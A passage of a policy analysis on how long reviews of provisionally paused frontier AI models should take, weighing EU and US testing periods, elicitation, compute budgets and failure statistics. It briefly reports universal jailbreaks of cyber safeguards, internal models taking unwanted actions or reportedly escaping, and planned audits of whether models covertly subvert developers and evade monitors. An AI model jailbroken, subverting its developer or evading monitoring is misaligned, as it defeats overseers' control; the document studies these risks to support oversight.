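Safeguard testing can be even faster. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours.

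### When a short test finds nothing

All of these tests were quick because they found something. A week of testing that finds nothing supports a much weaker conclusion, because a short test can easily miss an ability. Kimi K3 succeeded only once on The Last Ones. If its true success rate was one in ten, ten attempts would produce no success about 35% of the time, and the institutes would then have reported that it couldn't complete the range. At a true rate of one in a hundred, ten attempts would miss the ability about 90% of the time. UK AISI's optstop guards against this by requiring more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. The tool therefore saves the least time in searches for rare but dangerous successes, where a pause review would most need to save time.

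Repeating the tests more times wouldn't reveal a danger they don't cover. In July, UK AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Earlier tests that found no problems may have looked as reassuring as a short pause review would.

### Asking a narrower question

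Supporters of short deadlines can reply that many reviews don't need to establish everything a model can do. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that mandatory testing would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, network access and permissions. A pause order could similarly limit what reviewers have to test. If a single cyber test prompted the pause, they might only have to repeat it with the suspected fault removed, and wouldn't need to test the model's biology capabilities.

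They could also compare the model with others already in use. Kimi K3 would have been a fairly easy case. The gap between zero and 20 tasks is too large for a few unlucky runs to explain, so a week of testing gave useful evidence that the model was behind the leading models in cyber attack. Better elicitation could still narrow the gap.

A third narrow question is whether a fix works. Before redeploying an internal model that had taken unwanted actions, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where this had happened, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. Reviewers could run a replay like this quickly because the test cases already exist. But a replay only shows how the fix handles known problems, so it supports restoring limited, monitored use better than it supports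 ending all restrictions.

OpenAI's experience with Astra is the main reason to doubt that narrowing the question is enough. The company took 25 days even though it was asking about only one model and one level of cyber capability. A lower threshold might have allowed a faster decision, but it might also have stopped models that can break into one browser and little else.

The case for a short deadline also depends on what happens if it passes without an answer. If the pause then ends automatically, a developer could benefit from slow access or a broken test, and reviewers would be releasing a model because they ran out of time. If the pause continues until reviewers have an answer, a deadline of days is far less risky, but the developer no longer knows when it can resume work. A short deadline is easiest to defend when the first decision can be to extend the pause for a stated reason and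 a fixed period.

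## The case for a review of about a month

Two official documents give a time for testing frontier models, and in both it is about a month. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. An American executive order of June 2026 gives government agencies up to 30 days with certain models. Both are meant for ordinary testing, mostly of models being prepared for release, and neither sets a deadline for deciding a pause. The case for using their figures depends on what testers were meant to do in that time.

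### The European 20 business days

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks that include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber attack and large-scale manipulation. Appendix 3.4 lists what their testing teams must receive, including "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations". The appropriate amount of time depends on the risk and on the test method, including how new the method is. As an example, the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most of these risks and test methods.

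The duty is to allow enough time for competent work, and the 20 days are an example. Charnock and colleagues write that the Code "requires" signatories to give evaluators at least 20 business days, which goes further than the text. A company could argue that it had complied by allowing 12 days for a simple, well-established test, while even 20 days might be too short for an entirely new kind of test.

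The 20 days include designing the tests and analysing the results as well as the access window, so they are closer to the length of a whole assessment. They don't include negotiating access or deciding what to do about the findings. The provision applies to a company's own testing teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to independent outside evaluators.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may use other appropriate means to show that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, were due to start a year later. The 20-day period is therefore not legally binding in itself, but a developer that ignores the Code needs another way to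 show the Commission that it complies with the Act.

The Code may have influence beyond its signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and thought it might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses eight developers, three of them Chinese, against the Code's Appendices 3.4 and 3.5.

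Part of the Code already works rather like a pause review, in that a quick test can lead to a slower one. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training. These tests don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. Depending on the results, the company then broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full one, which is slower and includes the 20 days.

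Two of the Code's exceptions would cause problems in a pause. One lets a company skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. A credible alarm would probably count as such grounds, in which case a flagged model would lose the exception even if its scores were low.

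A company is also excused if it searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. If reviewers of a paused model only began looking for evaluators on the day of the alarm, such a search would take up the whole month.

### What a fourth week allows

Charnock and colleagues give the fullest published argument for a month. With one to three weeks, they write, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run public benchmarks, reuse shared prompts and try basic red-teaming, which gives a rough idea of whether a model is near a dangerous threshold. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolding for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. Longer periods let evaluators do these things and repeat tests often enough for sound statistics. The paper uses the Code's 20 business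 days as its standard for these longer periods.

This argument depends heavily on the five business days that a 20-business-day review adds to a three-week one. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how those days could matter. METR learned of a possible bug on the ninth day and had at most a week left to rerun its tests. With 20 business days, it would have had nearly three weeks left.

The paper assumes the number of testers stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra hours, which a bigger team could supply sooner. Four people working for 20 days and 16 people working for five both put in 80 days of work. The bigger team would read transcripts faster, but it would still have to build a new test before debugging it, and debug it before trusting the results. These steps are the best reason to think that some of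 the month would be needed however many people worked on the review.

Better access can make up for some lost time. For example, if evaluators can see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, they need fewer repeated runs to get a precise estimate. But Charnock and colleagues also point out that testers usually need more time to use deeper access, and that extra information about a model is less useful if nobody has time to read it.

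The Code likewise treats time as one of several things testing teams need. Appendix 3.4 also entitles them to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, relevant information about training data and past results, and enough computing power to run tests side by side and repeat them. Engineers should also help them find bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A month-long review without these things would fall well short of what the Code describes.

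AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, covers some of the same ground for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets "minimum operating conditions", including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators see the developer's own test results, details of the model's training and its known vulnerabilities, where relevant. The standard applies only where developers and evaluators adopt it, because the forum isn't a regulator.

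AEF-1 adds little direct support for a month-long review. Charnock and colleagues rely on it to specify what evaluators should be given, but they take their 20 business days from the Code. They expect shared standards to shorten negotiations over terms, so AEF-1 could still save time in a pause review. If the parties had agreed to such terms before an alarm, testers could spend more of the month testing.

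Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer window has drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to oversee the evaluation, the release may be delayed, and the model may change during the 20 business days. The last problem matters much less if the pause stops training. If the order halts only the model's use, the developer could go on training, and the reviewers' findings a month later would apply to an outdated checkpoint.

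### The American 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order tells security agencies, led by the National Security Agency, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A model that meets the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks to examine it before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the period for this examination as "up to 30 days".

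Developers take part voluntarily. The order doesn't require a license or government clearance before a release, so it gives the agencies no power to hold a model back on day 31, whatever they have found. The government may have other ways to do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

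Like a pause review, the process has two stages. A first test identifies the worrying models, and a closer examination follows. But only cyber capability makes a model "covered", so the order gives no guidance on how long to spend reviewing a model paused because of a biology result, and biology is likely to require the slowest tests.

The agencies had until 1 August to define covered frontier models and set up the voluntary framework for access. Mingyan Liu wrote for the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October that the threshold was classified, the order didn't publicly define a covered model, and there were no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Outsiders therefore can't check which models qualify for the 30 days or whether the agencies find that time sufficient.

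Liu's main objection is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Liu concedes that this would take extra time, but the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. If the assessors had to work within the same 30-day limit, the agencies would have less time for their own testing.

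### A floor and a ceiling

If the American order's 30 days are calendar days, they contain 20 to 22 weekdays, almost the same as the European Code's 20 business days. The Code's period is meant to be the minimum evaluators get for most tests, whereas the order's is the longest the government can have a model before trusted partners get it. An American agency that used all 30 days would have only slightly more time than the minimum the Code considers appropriate.

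Using the European Code's 20 business days as a review deadline would turn a minimum into a maximum. Reviewers would also have more to do in that time than the Code's testers, because they would have to obtain the model, settle any disagreements and reach a decision. To keep the 20 days for testing, as in the Code, a pause order could start the clock only when testers have the model and the other resources in Appendix 3.4, and add separate time for the decision.

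Neither figure seems to rest on a measurement. Appendix 3.4 gives no reason for choosing 20 days. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, the chairs who led the drafting describe nine months of work, several rounds of comments and "difficult trade-offs", but they don't mention the 20 days. The public call for evaluators, which is a different task, also lasts 20 days. This weakly suggests that the drafters found four working weeks a convenient round figure.

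The Congressional Research Service gives no technical reason for the American 30-day period either. Demis Hassabis's proposal for a new standards body also has developers sharing models up to 30 days before release, so some people in the industry can accept a month, but reviewers may need longer to find what they are looking for.

Charnock and colleagues based their paper on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They cite METR's report on o3 and a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 to show the limits of short testing windows. They ran no experiment comparing three weeks of testing with four on the same model. They found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, although red-teamers had early snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch. There were too few long evaluations for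 anyone to work out from experience that 20 days was the right number.

The European figure is also getting old for this field. The chairs wrote in July 2025 and cited o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. They recommended reviewing the chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years. Tests that suited those models may take more or less time on the models of late 2026.

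### Too long for some reviews and too short for others

A month is expensive if reviewers only need to confirm something testers have already seen. At an assumed $4.8 million per idle day of training, 28 days would cost the developer about $134 million. Repeating one successful attack should take far less time. The Code itself sets much shorter limits where speed matters more than depth. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies must report a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure within two days.

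A month may be too short. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American scheme could leave gaps if the length of the review is "insufficient to identify potential risks", but it doesn't say what length would be sufficient. It also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part or if the definition covers too few models.

The European Commission's Code gives another reason for doubt. It requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. Its separate rules on protecting models from theft describe a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. The Code doesn't require capability testers to match that attacker, but if the people misusing a model were equally persistent, 20 business days of testing would cover only a small part of what they might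 try.

Even a month could be too short if the reviewing office has too few staff. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter complained that employees of the EU's AI Office constantly face urgent deadlines, and backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. An alarm could come while reviewers are busy with other work, leaving them much less than a month for the review.

Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about whether 20 days is enough. They argue that this lets evaluators build their own tests and repeat them. Yet the lowest of their three access levels also comes with at least 20 business days, and they write that evaluators at this level have "insufficient time to re-run or design bespoke evaluations". They consider the lowest level suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. The middle level, for models with significant jumps in capability, has the same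 minimum.

Only the highest level calls for more than 20 business days. It gives evaluators full access to the model's internal workings, and Charnock and colleagues suggest it for models with a large jump in capability when the decision to deploy depends on the test results. A model under a provisional pause will often fit this description. Under their scheme, reviewers of such a model should expect to need at least a month, and there is no upper limit.

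## The case for a review of two months or more

Charnock and colleagues set no upper limit on reviews of the riskiest models. The case for two months or more depends largely on what reviewers would do with the extra time. Some dangers appear only after people have used a model for a while. New abilities may need tests that nobody has written yet. To find out why a model behaves as it does, reviewers may have to go through its training data and study its internal workings, and hiring more people speeds this up only so far.

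### Dangers that surface late

The best-known evidence for a long review is an anonymous account, in the Financial Times report of April 2025, that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The testing period lasted six months, according to The Decoder. A review of 20 business days that began on the same day as the testing would have ended about a month before the discovery.

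The delay is weaker evidence about today's reviews than it seems. The account appeared more than two years after the tests and doesn't name the capabilities. Some testers joined late, so the two months may have included much less working time. In 2022, testers also had few ready-made tests for dangerous capabilities and were still learning how to use a model of this kind. A team with today's tests might find the same capabilities within days, but today's models can do far more than GPT-4, so there is more to search.

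Even a well-prepared team may miss some dangers. *why we should regulate ai before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that dangerous capabilities may not become apparent until a system is used in complex real situations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns that arose during internal use, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. But observing a model in use is also risky. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a powerful model could cause unacceptable harm inside the company, and that thieves might steal it even if nobody is using it.

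A longer pause lets reviewers learn from long use only if the order allows some use. If the order stops all use, the model builds up no record, and 60 idle days provide no more evidence than six. Reviewers would have to run the model themselves on long tasks in a sealed environment, or let a small group use it under close monitoring. The risk of theft continues throughout the pause, because the model is still on the developer's servers.

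### Waiting 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period of about this length for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he calls for a law against using a new and significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until the period has passed. He suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially (quoted in Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

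The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, which then do the same. Amodei thinks letting this happen without human involvement would be dangerous. The wait would also give human researchers time to study each new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic has committed to a much shorter version. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at developing later ones. During that time, staff may still use the model for security and safety research if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use.

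These are routine waits before one particular use of a model, not reviews of a pause. Each wait begins when training ends, whether or not anyone has raised an alarm, and nobody has to reach a verdict by the last day. Amodei's proposed rule wouldn't by itself stop a developer from selling access to the model in the meantime.

Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets part of this objection as being about an American pause that China doesn't join. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. That power is much closer to a provisional pause, but the 60 to 90 days apply to the waiting period, not to a block.

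The proposal still gives some support to a long review. If the head of a leading developer thinks the industry can accept a wait of two or three months after every major advance, even with no sign of danger, a wait of the same length is harder to call excessive when there is a specific alarm. The comparison is imperfect because a pause on training or on all use is a heavier burden on a developer than a ban on one use. Anthropic's own choice is also evidence against a long review, since it took on less than a quarter of the shortest period its chief executive wants to make law. A plausible reason for the gap is that a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would hold all of them back.

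*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and which would make models more capable. The post compares the 14-day rule to a written instruction that no software enforces.

If the wait started on the day the developer filed a checkpoint's fingerprint, an outside auditor could at least check the start date. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.

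The auditor could also use the filed fingerprint to check later whether a model in use was the registered one. Filing it wouldn't prove that the developer hadn't changed the model in the meantime. The rules would have to specify which updates restart the review period, because even a few more minutes of training would change the fingerprint.

A pause review of any length could use the fingerprint, and filing it on the first day would prevent confusion about which version of the model is under review. METR didn't learn which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final until a week into its work.

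### Four months inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors show how much time evaluators plan for to investigate why a model behaves as it does. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed up four organisations for what it calls embedded assessments, which give outsiders access to some of the internal material its own researchers use. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research has the longest stated schedule, with a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer, which it breaks down into four claims:

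- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo will get training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training. For the third, it will see behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring has flagged. A good result on the second claim alone might only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Evidence from training and internal use can make that result more convincing, but a tester with a week's access to a finished model wouldn't have it.

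Apollo's plan calls for 24 person-months of work. Doing it in one month would take 24 people, and OpenAI's researchers would have to answer all their questions at once.

Transluce has six weeks to check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure how far a model acts as its developers intend. The two organisations also intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The first assessment alone takes longer than the European code's 20 business days. A review that relied on the developer's tests would need to allow time for such a check or take the tests on trust.

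METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The terms thezvi quotes don't include a duration for either project.

These figures are all plans, and nobody yet knows whether Apollo will need the full four months or more. The assessments also focus mainly on alignment and safeguards, so they're a reasonable guide for a pause ordered because a model seemed to be deceiving its developer. If the pause was ordered because of a model's skill at breaking into computers, reviewers might not need to know what its training rewarded.

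The terms may limit what the assessors can learn, however long they stay. According to thezvi, they have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, and each confirmation could delay a report.

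Arranging access also took time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The company signed these more limited agreements 65 days later. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI has since dismissed, described auditors negotiating over small improvements in their access. The parties presumably didn't spend all 65 days negotiating, but a 60-day review that began without an agreement could end before the assessors gained access.

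### Lifting a pause on evidence alone

Some people would drop the fixed date and keep a pause in force until there is good evidence that lifting it is safe. Their best reason is that a model is no safer on day 61 than on day 60 unless somebody has learned or fixed something. Requiring evidence also gives the developer a strong reason to help reviewers get it, whereas a developer that knows the pause will lapse anyway loses little by answering them slowly.

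According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers. The company says it pauses training or holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and Reuters reports that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.

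Others apply the idea to the whole field. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Lifland wants to prevent the development of AI that could threaten human existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. These are standards for when the whole industry should continue, and a model could pass a review of one suspected capability long before anyone met either of them.

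The obvious objection is that such a pause may never end. Testing can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a strict reviewer could always ask for another test. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that a mature understanding of AI's risks "could easily take decades" of research. He wasn't discussing pauses, and he advised adopting imperfect safety practices early and continuing to revise them. But if reviewers required a mature understanding before lifting a pause, the pause could also last decades.

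Supporters of an open-ended halt do not necessarily want a permanent one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The distinction may make little practical difference to a company with one paused model. *Proposal*, an online post about when AI laboratories should pause, considers having them delay a model indefinitely until adequate tests exist. It concludes that this would probably cost too much for them to agree.

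A rule based on evidence can fail in the opposite direction if the wrong people judge the evidence. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's training delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what counts as satisfied. An independent judge would help, but Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants governments to be able to block models. But to slow the field as a whole, he thinks capping the computing power that companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking each model until its safety catches up with its abilities.

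Unless reviewers have set their standard in advance, the length of such a pause depends on how cautious they are. Amodei's waiting period partly avoids this problem because an agency has to decide by a known date whether to extend it. The agency could keep extending it, but would have to decide again each time.

### What a 60-day wait would slow down

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would slow AI progress, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland belongs to. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. In the model, waiting 60 days before using each new system for AI research delays superintelligence by 126 days, and waiting 14 days delays it by 37.

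The delay is this small because research continues during the wait. Staff use the best model already available, which is only slightly behind the new one, so they still make most of the progress they would have made. The total presumably exceeds 60 days because the rule applies repeatedly. Each model arrives a little late, so staff start using it to develop its successor a little late, and the delays add up.

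Gould and Bostock compare the 126 days, about a third of a year, with the time Amodei hoped to gain. In his first essay on pacing, he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

Lifland gets similar results. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But his figures come from the same project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's. They are also the middle of very wide ranges.

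Neither estimate is about a provisional pause, which would stop one model once, but Lifland's figure for Anthropic's training delay is somewhat closer. In his model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true effect is slightly larger. If that is roughly right, a two-month review of a single training run would slow society's progress very little, even if it hurt the developer a great deal. The delay alone would also add very little safety, so the case for the review would have to rest on what the reviewers found out.

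The result also depends on which activities the order stops. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. If a 60-day pause covered only release, the developer could spend the whole review using the suspect model to build a stronger one.

All of these forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly AI will take over AI research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model, mainly changing the assumption about how fast AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement is useful in practice. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in June 2027 if that skill improves as fast as the original model assumes, and in February 2029 if it improves more slowly. That 20-month gap is nearly five times the delay Gould and Bostock attribute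 to a 60-day wait.

The forecast's date and its estimate of how much a wait would change that date both depend on how much new models speed up research. A wait delays a developer only to the extent that the new model would have sped up its research more than the old one does. If new models help less than the AI Futures Project expects, a 60-day wait would probably cause a delay of less than 126 days, and if they help much more, the delay could be considerably longer.

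## Does more testing time change the finding?

People who would review a pause in days and people who would take months disagree first about whether extra testing changes the result. If a model scores about the same after a week as it would after two months, most of a long review is wasted. If its scores keep rising as testers learn how to use it, a short review could lead reviewers to lift the pause on a dangerous model. Both happen, and which one to expect depends on the capability being tested and on what reviewers do with the extra time.

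### The elicitation cycle

Much of the extra time in a longer assessment goes into elicitation, which testers do in a loop:

1. They run the whole test suite with standard tools and prompts.
2. They read the failed attempts to find out what went wrong. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions, misused a tool, run out of computing budget or met a broken task.
3. They fix the faults that have nothing to do with ability, for example by rewriting a prompt or repairing a tool.
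4. They raise the computing budget where the model was still making progress when it ran out.
5. They run the suite again and compare the scores.

The loop ends when another round barely raises the score, or when the testers' access runs out.

Testers can't easily predict which change to a test setup will matter, so a team with time for only one experiment could well pick one that makes little difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports both a small gain and a large one. A prompt telling the model to use its tools heavily and to start by writing its own tests raised its score on a software engineering benchmark from 80.8% to 81.4%. On an automated test of AI research skills, an experimental scaffold more than doubled what the model achieved with the standard one.

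The developer's own tools aren't always the best choice either. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its coding models, it estimated a time horizon of under an hour. With METR's own scaffold, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. The two task sets weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but reviewers who had used only Codex would probably have greatly underestimated the model.

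METR has repeatedly warned that it had too little time for this work. It spent about one working day on elicitation for each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, and acknowledges that other scaffolds might draw out much more capability. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes a similar caveat about o3. METR had tested that model in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) likewise describe their joint test of OpenAI's o1 as preliminary and partial.

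These statements are expectations. METR didn't test o3 for another month and publish the difference, so the statements don't show how much more a longer test would have found. Measuring that requires testing the same model with both a small effort and a large one.

### What a larger computing budget reveals

UK AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* examines one part of the testing effort, the computing budget. It describes how models' success changes with the number of tokens they may use on a task. The cyber part of the study covered ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The researchers recorded the point at which each successful attempt solved the task, so the same runs also gave them the score for every smaller budget.

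All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the briefing. The paper counts a model as still improving if its score rises by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. The effect was larger on the hardest tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, no model found a solution with fewer than 10 million tokens.

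UK AISI had previously measured cyber time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. At that budget, the best recent models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human roughly two hours. At 50 million tokens, the same models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. A reviewer with a threshold of one working day would have reached opposite verdicts at the two budgets.

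The gap also seems to be growing. Among the past year's models, the trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A fixed budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for the one under review. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the limit UK AISI had set for its simulated networks.

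Extra computing adds little on some tests. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million, and the score rose by 0.3 points. On a difficult software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 percentage points. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In the cyber tests, the researchers told the models whether each submission was correct and let them continue if it wasn't. That seems fair for cyber attacks, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. A model can't check on a computer whether a laboratory protocol would work, so a biology review may gain less from bigger token budgets and more from tests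 with people.

The budget finding is therefore strongest for pauses ordered over cyber capability. Even there, the 14-hour figure comes from a curve fitted to short, self-contained tasks, and it doesn't mean a model could do 14 hours of a real attacker's work. The study does establish that a low score at a small budget is poor evidence for lifting a pause.

### How long a round takes

The computing time for each round is easy to estimate. Suppose a suite has 200 tasks, the model makes five attempts at each, and each attempt takes three hours. A full round then needs 3,000 hours of run time. If the testers can run 20 attempts at once, the round takes 150 hours, or 6.25 days. If they can run 100 at once, it takes 30 hours, or 1.25 days.

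People then have to read the results. If 300 of the 1,000 attempts fail and each takes 15 minutes to read, that is 75 hours, or about two days for five people. Four rounds, with two days of reading and repairs between rounds, would take 31 days with 20 attempts running at once, or 11 days with 100. Better access to the model would therefore save nearly three weeks without changing the tests.

Larger token budgets make each attempt longer. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that a 3.3-hour limit on one benchmark corresponded to about 7.3 million tokens, or 2.2 million an hour. At that pace, a 50-million-token attempt would take almost 23 hours. If every attempt in the example used its full budget, a round would take 47 days with 20 attempts running at once and more than nine days with 100.

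Testers can avoid most of the added time by raising the budget only for tasks the model hasn't solved. With 60 such tasks and five attempts at each, the extra runs would take about 14 days with 20 running at once, or three days with 100.

More machines can't shorten a single attempt, though, because each step depends on the one before it. UK AISI estimates, in work it hasn't yet published, that an agent needs billions of tokens for a task that would take a person a week. At 2.2 million tokens an hour, one billion takes 19 days. Models may well run faster than that, but if the alarm concerns week-long projects, a single fair attempt at one could take longer than a short review.

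UK AISI is working on two ways to reduce the compute that testing requires. One is to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens stop enabling a model to complete new tasks. The other is to forecast results at high token budgets from runs at lower ones. A reliable forecast would greatly strengthen the case for short reviews, but the institute still lists forecasting as an open question.

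### What a run of failures proves

If the model still fails after the testers have done all this, the number of attempts limits how high its true success rate could plausibly be.

If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

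For ten failures, this gives an upper bound of about 26%. If the true rate were any higher, ten straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For 60 failures, the bound is about 5%. For larger numbers, it is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 attempts.

The table gives the bound for one task and the computing time needed to reach it with 20 attempts at once.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on success rate | Time at 3 hours per attempt | Time at 23 hours per attempt |
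|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 3 hours | 23 hours |
| 10 | 26% | 3 hours | 23 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 9 hours | 2.9 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1.9 days | 14.4 days |

Five attempts per task, the number used in the example above and in UK AISI's study, are enough to compare models across a suite but far too few to rule out success on any particular task. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1% for each of ten long tasks would take about 29 days, even with 100 attempts running at once.

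Whether 5% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can retry. Someone with 20 independent tries at a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. For cyberattacks, where a failed attempt may cost a few dollars and go unnoticed, reviewers would want a much lower bound. A lower bound matters less if every failure exposes the attacker.

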